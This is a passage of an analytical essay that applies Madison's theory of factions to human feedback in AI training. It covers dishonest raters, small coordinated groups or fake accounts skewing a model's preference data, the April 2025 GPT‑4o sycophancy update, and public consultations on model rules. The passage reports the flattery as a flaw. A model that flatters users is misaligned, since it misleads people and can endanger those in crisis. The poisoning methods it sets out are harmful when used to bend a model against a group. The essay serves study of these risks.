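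The distrust that Madison relied on also disappears, since raters who work alone have no accomplices to distrust. However, Madison thought that conscience restrains people less as their group grows, so a rater may judge an answer more fairly in private than in an angry crowd. This could reduce the number of raters who share an unjust motive, but it does not help once most of them do.

### Whether scattered raters are safer because they cannot conspire

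Scattering raters in a large pool makes it harder for a few of them to slant a model together, because hired raters mostly work alone and would struggle to find allies. This is an advantage, but it mainly protects the majority.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B, but everyone's preference is mild enough that they pick their favourite only 73 per cent of the time. If nobody coordinates, A wins about 55 per cent of comparisons. If the 60 per cent agree always to pick A, it wins 71 per cent. If only the 40 per cent coordinate and always pick B, B wins 56 per cent. Preventing coordination therefore reduces the larger group's margin, but it also stops the smaller group from winning, which Madison already trusted the vote to do.

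The same isolation stops an outvoted group from defending itself. In the college chatbot example, low-income students who never hear about the Pell Grant are unlikely to find one another and agree to ask for it.

Scattering raters does protect a minority when its best hope is a compromise. In the earlier example, where 55 per cent of raters rank three answers X, C, Y and 45 per cent rank them C, Y, X, standard training puts the compromise, C, first. The majority could change this by pretending to like C least. If they all did, raters would appear to prefer X to the other answers 55 per cent of the time on average, Y 50 per cent and C only 45 per cent. But X overtakes C only if more than 35 per cent of all raters lie, which is nearly two thirds of the majority. Strangers working alone are unlikely to manage that, so here the difficulty of coordinating protects the minority, as Madison hoped.

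### What a single rater can gain by lying

Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that such lies are a known weakness of Borda count, the voting rule that standard training follows. Other training methods have the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who will answer dishonestly if that makes the trained model suit them better. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by answering as though they had different values. They proved that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the least satisfied group.

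Their proof for the other method, which aims for the highest total value, uses two raters and two answers. Answer A is moderately detailed and moderately warm, while answer B is more detailed but not warm at all. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 only about warmth. Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
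| Rater 2's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 pretends to have | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the winner from A to B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can reduce the average benefit to almost nothing.

A developer also cannot simply switch to a fully strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by lying. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that any such method either always obeys one particular rater or always chooses between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues used it to show that, with k raters, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With a thousand raters that is a thousandth, so the guarantee gets worse as the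 pool grows. This is a worst case, and ordinary datasets may be much less extreme.

One proposed compromise estimates each rater's values separately and then takes the median for each feature of an answer. Suppose five raters' values for warmth are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. If the last rater claims 200, the average jumps from 1.2 to 40.8, but the median stays at 1. Raters still have some incentive to lie because the estimates contain errors, but that incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more judgments. A larger pool brings the median closer to the average but increases another source of error. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many judgments from each one to keep that error constant.

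The median also ignores people with an unusual need. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has the higher average value, but the median student slightly prefers other content, so the chatbot would leave the grant out. From the ratings alone, a developer can't tell a student who badly needs the information from one who exaggerates. A rule that resists exaggeration will therefore overlook some real needs.

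The paper's results are all proofs, which assume that raters know how the company combines their answers and care about the outcome. A paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie about how warm an answer should be. Users have more reason to lie, but few know how the company uses their clicks.

### How small an organised group can be

Raters who act together can achieve more than one who acts alone. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that agree on how to alter their own data so that a company's model will learn what they want. Its main example is gig work, where platforms use machine learning to rank and sort freelancers. A group adds an inconspicuous signal to its data, such as a formatting detail in a résumé, and attaches the label it wants the model to associate with that signal.

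Their formula links the group's share of the data to its success. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change the behaviour they predict, gives the simplest version:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

α is the group's share of the population, and ξ is how common the signal already is in everybody's unaltered data. S(α) is the chance that the trained model gives the group's chosen label to a new case that carries the signal. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum for S(α), assuming the model fits its data perfectly. The table shows this minimum for several values, with a dash where there is no guarantee.

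| Group's share (α) | Signal in 0.01% of data | Signal in 0.1% | Signal in 1% | Signal in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1% | – |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A tiny group can control what the model learns about a rare subject, because hardly anyone else's data bears on it. On a common subject, the group competes with everybody else, so only a large group is guaranteed that control.

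The researchers tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with IT skills. When group members could change both the résumé and its label, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When they could change only the résumé, they needed a few hundred. The group needed fewer members when the researchers scrambled some of the other labels, which fits the idea that the group competes with other patterns in the data. Real models do not fit their data perfectly, and Hardt and colleagues revised their paper in 2024 to correct how the theory handles this.

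This research mostly concerns models that sort things into categories, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models. If something similar holds for raters, organised minorities could benefit from coordinating on subjects that hardly anyone else rates. Speakers of African American Language, for example, could agree to rate requests written in their own variety, which current preference data barely contain. Hardt and colleagues mention the possibility of collective action on behalf of a vulnerable group. But a small hostile group could also coordinate its ratings. If few people rate answers about a particular ethnic minority, a few dozen people who despise that minority could supply most of the judgments, and the thousands of fair-minded raters working on other subjects would do little to outweigh them.

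A larger population does not obviously prevent this, since the formula contains only shares. But *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) found in experiments on artificial data that absolute numbers matter too. A group can pool its members' data to estimate which changes will be most effective, and a bigger group gets better estimates. One per cent of 10 million users is 1,000 times as many people as one per cent of 10,000, which would make the group's estimation errors about 32 times smaller. The paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. However, someone has to recruit those 100,000 people and get them to follow instructions, which is the difficulty Madison had in mind.

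Real campaigns are also less united than these models assume. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) observe that campaigns usually split into several groups that share a broad aim but differ in size, strategy and specific goals. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) adds that members differ in how much they know about the system they want to influence. Battiloro and colleagues show that each group can estimate its own influence while knowing only part of what the others are doing, so full agreement may not be necessary, though Madison might have expected such divisions to weaken a faction.

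### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

The best-known case of chatbot users acting together began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested on Reddit and X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way within five days and restored the model for paying subscribers.

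Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts on X from about the first week. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), she found that some users had built their work around GPT‑4o and others were attached to it as a companion. She concluded that losing the choice of model turned individual grievances into a protest about fairness and autonomy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme and found that 11 per cent were about collective action. These users found one another, saw that they were numerous and made a joint demand in less time than a letter took to cross the United States in Madison's day.

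The success lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the campaign revived. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* (2026) reports that users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

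IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly that the effort to save GPT‑4o is still going eight months after its removal, reports that 23,930 people had signed the campaign's main petition by October 2026. A later petition asking OpenAI to release the model for non-commercial research had 472 signatures, and just over 30 people attended a vigil outside the company's headquarters. Signing the main petition took a minute, but getting people to do more was still hard, even online.

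The two sides also disagreed about how many supporters GPT‑4o had. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT‑5 automatically for months, and that free users could not choose GPT‑4o at all. Madison had written in 1791 that a larger country makes people's real opinion harder to ascertain. OpenAI held the usage records and had designed the menu that affected them, so the campaigners could neither check the figure nor produce a better one.

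Most of ChatGPT's users took no part, so the campaigners were an organised minority who could influence the decision only by acting together. They could also withhold money, which hired raters cannot. It is less clear whether restoring the model protected them. Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths, and Clubic reports that in several of those cases the person had discussed suicide at length with GPT‑4o. Some of the users who wanted the model back may have been among those it could harm most. By contrast, the people whose approving clicks helped make GPT‑4o more flattering that April did so without a hashtag, a petition or any knowledge that others were clicking the same way.

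### Simulated agreement

Automated accounts let one person pose as many users. Hardt and colleagues cite people who created bots to influence navigation services that rely on users' reports. Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes have also proved open to manipulation. A company that trains on the reactions of anonymous users faces the same risk, because it may count one person's many accounts as separate people.

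Madison described an early form of this problem in *Public Opinion*, where he wrote that the larger a country is, the easier its opinion is to counterfeit. He also wrote that people respect an opinion more when they believe the country holds it, and that individuals feel less significant in a larger country. A counterfeit majority can therefore do damage both through its own votes and by persuading real people that they are alone in disagreeing.

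Size still offers some protection on popular subjects. If 200 real users split 120 to 80 over some kind of answer, 50 fake accounts could reverse the result to 130 to 120. If 200,000 users split in the same proportion, reversing the result would take more than 40,000. But a pool of millions may contain only 200 judgments about the needs of a small group, so small groups benefit least from the pool's size and are the easiest to outvote with fake accounts.

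### Defences and the majority they miss

As a defence against bad data, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentively each user compares answers and using those estimates to build the training data. This could remove careless clicks, which matter because users have no obligation to answer consistently. It would probably not remove the ratings of an organised group, because its members pay close attention and answer consistently.

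Other defences limit how much any one person can change the result. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against a company that uses differential privacy, a training method that keeps any one person's data from affecting the model much. The protection weakens when many people change their data in the same way, so it probably raises the number of people a group needs to influence the model but doesn't stop a large group. The median rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose also limits individual influence, but its supporting proofs assume simplified models of raters. They mention research on paying raters in ways that reward honesty, but consider this impractical in many real applications.

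A company can also search for accounts that vote alike. Suppose 300 new accounts all prefer answers in a particular dialect. They could belong to one person with a grudge, or to 300 speakers of the dialect who heard about the feedback button from one another. If they belong to real speakers and the company discards them, it removes the few judgments that could have taught the model to serve that group.

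An ordinary majority passes all of these checks because its members are real, attentive and honest, each has only one vote, and they have never been in contact. If they prefer an answer that harms somebody else, the company has no conspiracy to detect.

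## Chosen raters compared with mass user feedback

If an honest majority of raters prefers a harmful answer, someone has to notice the harm and have the power to act on it. Madison gave part of that job to elected representatives. AI companies give a loosely similar role to people such as hired raters and expert testers, though users don't elect them.

### Madison's case for a chosen body

Madison hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views". He expected a large republic to choose better ones because it has more candidates for each seat and makes it harder for them to win by trickery. But he warned that "the effect may be inverted" if people with factious tempers or local prejudices won office and then betrayed the public.

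The argument about having more people to choose from applies to hiring as well as to elections. If one applicant in fifty would make a good rater, a company that needs 40 can expect to find them among 2,000 applicants but not among 200. But the company decides who is suitable, as voters do in a republic, so more applicants make it easier to find raters who suit the company, whether or not they would serve its users well.

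Madison's argument that large electorates are harder to trick doesn't apply to hiring raters. A candidate who needs 10,000 votes has to deceive thousands of people, but a would-be rater only has to pass one employer's test, and can do that by learning the expected answers, however many people apply. Demagogues have little to gain, though, because nobody becomes a rater by stirring up a crowd. The employer is a more likely source of betrayal than the raters, since it could instruct decent raters to reward answers that keep people chatting.

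Madison's warning that a representative with too many electors loses touch with their circumstances applies even more strongly to raters. The Constitution allowed at most one House member for every 30,000 people. In its first statement on the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a team as small as the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT judged answers for all of them, each contractor would represent 12.5 million users, more than 400 times the constitutional minimum per House member. House members also went home and heard complaints, while a hired rater typically sees a request on a screen and knows nothing about the person who might send it.

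### Who appoints the raters

Coyne describes how OpenAI vetted the InstructGPT contractors. Applicants flagged sensitive speech and ranked answers, and OpenAI's researchers generally turned away those whose judgements matched their own less than 75 per cent of the time. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded, and rated their own ability to recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive. Once hired, the contractors worked from instructions the researchers had written and took hard cases to them in a shared chat room. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences and, through them, to the organisation's.

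For its 2022 dataset, Anthropic instead chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, and it banned only a few whose work was very poor. It largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. But it kept a channel open for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks reduced the workers' independence, though perhaps unavoidably.

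The table compares these raters with elected representatives, with the staff who try out OpenAI's models before release, and with users who click.

| | Who selects them | Test | Whose instructions | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | Voters | Winning an election | Their own judgment, within the law | Voters |
| InstructGPT contractors | OpenAI | Agreement with its researchers | OpenAI's | OpenAI |
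| Anthropic's crowd workers, 2022 | Anthropic | Quality of their conversations | Anthropic's, in broad terms | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's expert testers | OpenAI | Experience in designing models | OpenAI's principles and their own taste | OpenAI |
| Users who click | Themselves | None | Nobody's | Nobody |

Appointed raters, like Madison's representatives, are few and chosen, but users cannot vote them out, and elections were supposed to keep representatives honest. Users who think the raters have served them badly can complain or leave, as the campaigners for GPT‑4o threatened to do, but this puts pressure on the company and only indirectly on its raters. Users who click feedback buttons are independent of the company, but they answer only for themselves and have no duty to consider anyone else.

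### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update brought the two kinds of rater into direct conflict. According to OpenAI, it was one in a series of changes to the model's personality and helpfulness, five of which had been released since GPT‑4o's launch the previous May. For each update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. This one combined the thumbs signal with candidate improvements to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen some cases in which memory made flattery worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly.

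OpenAI then ran automated tests of the candidate model's maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, but those that could block a launch mostly concerned users with bad intentions. OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health too, but it had no launch test for sycophancy, its word for excessive flattery and agreement. Next, it ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their clicks, choices and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model.

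Experienced model designers also tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this testing. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Others had vaguer doubts, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had sensed something its other measurements missed.

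An A/B test can miss harm to a small group of users, however many users it includes. Suppose a new version raises the share of thumbs-up clicks from 80 to 84 per cent among 98 per cent of users and lowers it from 80 to 40 per cent among the other 2 per cent. The overall share still rises to about 83 per cent. Flattery is even harder to catch, because the people it harms may also be clicking thumbs-up.

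The case only weakly supports Madison's belief that a few chosen people can see what a count of preferences misses. The testers did not name the problem, and OpenAI has not said how many had doubts or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If testers have vague doubts about half of all updates, acting on those doubts would stop many good ones. Users also deserve some of the credit for exposing the problem. Although their clicks had helped cause it, their feedback after the launch was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

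OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Volunteers are likely to be keen users, so they may be no better than the A/B test at representing someone in a crisis. More importantly, appointed staff can now overrule a favourable user test. This resembles the independent power that Madison distrusted in *Federalist* 51, because it protects a minority only as long as the people who hold it want to.

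### How far experts and crowd workers agree

If experts and ordinary raters nearly always agreed, it would matter little which group a company asked. Researchers usually measure agreement on scales such as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders who had labelled texts for 14 research papers, using 20 texts per paper. Crowd workers agreed with the coders at an average alpha of 0.199, and language models at 0.329. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, and agreement with the original coders doesn't prove that a label is correct. But these results give a company little reason to think that crowd workers will judge as its own trained staff would.

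*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well chatbots support people's ability to make their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers judge 900 answers, with about five judgments per answer. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others had an alpha of 0.320, compared with 0.583 between OpenAI's model o3 and the human average. The researchers tended to side with o3 in the disagreements they inspected, which suggests that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

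Results like these encourage developers to replace crowd workers with models. But agreement with the average rating is weak evidence that a model will protect a minority. Suppose four raters give an answer 5 for safety and a fifth, who belongs to the group it insults, gives it 1. The average is 4.2, so a model that gives the answer 4 agrees closely with the average but not with the fifth rater, who may have been the only one to see the problem.

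Experts can differ from crowd workers in a consistent direction. In the DICES conversations, when a safety expert disagreed with the crowd majority, the expert was far more often the one who said "unsafe". *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar pattern in replies to people discussing their troubles. Of the replies that the median expert considered dismissive, 48 per cent seemed validating or understanding to at least one crowd worker. That figure may overstate the problem, because "at least one" becomes more likely as more people judge each reply. If three workers judged each reply independently, each would need only about a 20 per cent chance of missing the dismissal to produce it. Still, a developer who trained on such workers' ratings would sometimes reward dismissive replies as kind ones.

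Experts also disagree with one another, so a company that appoints one expert may just be adopting that person's opinion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated 60 items on three qualities. Their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing a problem and 0.40 for endorsing, though the last estimate is very uncertain (plausible range 0.04 to 0.64). If endorsing means backing up what the user says, it is the quality closest to the flattery in GPT‑4o, and so the one on which a company would most want reliable experts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should try to understand disagreement among experts rather than simply clean it out of their data.

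Most of these comparisons involve paid workers judging other people's conversations. Users who give thumbs ratings judge answers to their own requests and have a stake in them, so these studies are an uncertain guide to how thumbs data would compare with expert ratings.

Developers use all of these sources, often for the same model, as OpenAI did. Cursor's reliance on programmers' reactions suits its product because the company can usually learn something useful from a rejected edit. The GPT‑4o update suggests that the order in which a company consults these people matters less than whose objection can stop a launch.

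### What the raters are there to do

Whether a company should choose experts, a cross-section of the public or its own appointees as raters depends on what it wants from them. Coyne's three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence and holding authority) affect recruitment and later steps differently. He splits the second role in two, because raters can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks.

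| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the proportions |
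| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Depends on a further argument about fairness |

The same table shows why a quality check can be sensible in one project and harmful in another. Checking raters against the designers' labels makes sense if the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment. If the raters represent the public, this check removes the people whose disagreement the company was supposed to hear. In that case, Coyne also advises against measuring quality by agreement among raters, because a divided public should produce divided ratings.

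What a minority gets from a rater pool depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, Coyne thinks complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced, because the pool was never meant to represent anybody. If raters are evidence about what is harmful, variety matters more than exact proportions, since people outside a group may not foresee how an answer could hurt its members. A developer could then recruit 50 speakers of a dialect to judge answers about it, even if 1 per cent of users speak it. If raters represent the public's views or hold authority, they should roughly match the population, so a group that is 1 per cent of the population will be about 1 per cent of the raters.

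Raters most resemble Madison's legislature when they act as authorities, and Coyne calls raters in this role a "mini-legislature". He thinks a randomly chosen and representative group might have authority, provided the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, but that a single rater doesn't gain authority over anyone merely by being hired. One objection is that raters can't have independent authority over the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself.

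A randomly selected legislature gives up Madison's reasons for expecting representatives to refine public opinion. Its members are, on average, no more fit to govern than the public, and its majority will usually be the public's majority. One advantage of random selection over election is that nobody can win a seat by intrigue. Random selection also makes a decision easier to defend as the public's own, but it doesn't make the decision better for a minority. Coyne observes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept it when they might win many other votes. That reason is weak for people whose tastes or needs put them on the losing side each time.

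He would choose the role according to the question. He favours the designers' judgment on tone, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because nobody else has a strong claim to decide. He would consult the community on whether a song lyric is offensive, and people with the relevant knowledge on whether a medication dose is correct. He wants binding public input on whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer, even though the question of who won has a correct answer. On this approach, whether flattery endangers someone in a crisis is mostly a question of fact, so clinicians would be better placed to judge it than users, whose approval is weak evidence.

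Companies often mix the roles without saying so. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that this leaves open whose standard they should apply. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Their votes then look like a disagreement about the answer when the raters are using different definitions of "helpful".

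Coyne worries most that a company could shift part of its own blame for a harmful answer by saying that it trusted independent experts or deferred to the public, even though it controlled who took part and what counted. He recommends a separate process for each kind of question, though he admits that this takes more computing and that someone must still decide how much each process should count. That person can again favour the majority.

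### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked members of the public to write or judge the rules a model should follow. This builds on constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model compares answers using written principles, so people choose the principles rather than rate the answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited the public to help choose the principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, used Polis, an online platform for large discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

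Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's rules matched the company's existing ones in some areas and differed in others. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe training a model on the public's rules. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on the company's principles, and performed equally well on other tasks. This single comparison does not show which rules made the difference or whether members of minorities had proposed them.

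Voting on rules may protect a minority better than voting on answers. A person who would enjoy a particular joke about foreigners may still support a rule against demeaning people for where they come from, because the rule would protect them too. Madison's worry about people judging their own cause applies less when they don't know whose cases the rule will decide. A rule also covers groups too small to appear among the voters. However, a language model has to apply the rule, and Coyne points out that the model learns what the words mean from its training text. When applying a rule against demeaning people, the model could then catch an insult that is common in that text and miss one that only a small group would recognise.

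OpenAI has run its own consultations about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 it said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which had led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August. It covers about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 for each of the other countries.

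Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prepared requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is partly circular, since OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data. An average also can't show whether some groups agreed much less than others.

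OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns and tested its own proposals. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then had a model check whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher worked out that people would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But it becomes impractical for a researcher to read every response as the number of participants grows. Madison described a similar problem, in which a representative with too many electors knows too little about their circumstances.

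The proposals then went to internal review. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project by the consultancy OwnYourAI, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. It did not allow political messages tailored to particular people, which it thought could enable large-scale manipulation, and it deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards. Many participants had wanted both changes.

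OpenAI did roughly what Madison wanted from representatives when it refused tailored political messages. It considered what would happen if millions of people received such messages, which participants had no occasion to do because they judged each answer separately. But OpenAI also decided which requests participants saw and which of their wishes counted, and it did not go back to ask them whether its proposals reflected what they meant. It chose to focus on preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements among participants for later research, so a minority's objection could be dropped before the review began.

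### What the crowd wrote down

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the August study, preserves more of the disagreement. It publishes criteria that the same participants rated or wrote for 986 requests. For each request, people scored six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to apply, leaving about 15,000.

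Unlike a choice between two answers, these scores record how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 20 per cent who need the grant give "mention the Pell Grant" a 10 and the other 80 per cent give it −1. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the criterion counts in favour of mentioning the grant, which ordinary training on comparisons would have trained the model to leave out. The result is easy to reverse, though. If the majority's average falls below −2.5, perhaps because people exaggerate, the criterion counts against mentioning the grant.

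The fuller version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria and weights each criterion by its average score multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 17 people, about the average number of participants per request, therefore counts only about twice as much as one with the same average score from a single person. This helps someone with an unusual concern, whether or not the concern is reasonable, because only the person who wrote each added criterion rated it.

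The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request, provided they don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the fuller version includes one criterion to give relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary, while the shorter version doesn't mention Islam. A developer who wanted a single clear standard would naturally use the shorter one.

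On another request, CoVal's participants protected a group that the user wanted to harm. A manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model to object to discrimination and not to help him, even by legal means. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, by contrast, tended to vote against refusals. One example is weak evidence, and the researchers wrote the requests for the study. But the participants were judging an invented stranger's request, so they had nothing to gain from an answer that helped him. This puts them in the position of the uninvolved legislators on whom Carey's defence of Madison depends, unlike users who rate answers to their own requests.

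The criteria are only a rough guide to what people want. In a test with 982 people and 140 of the requests, a given person preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, at about 75 per cent of pairs. As with o3 and the crowd workers, a measure built from many people's judgments predicts the group better than it predicts individual members.
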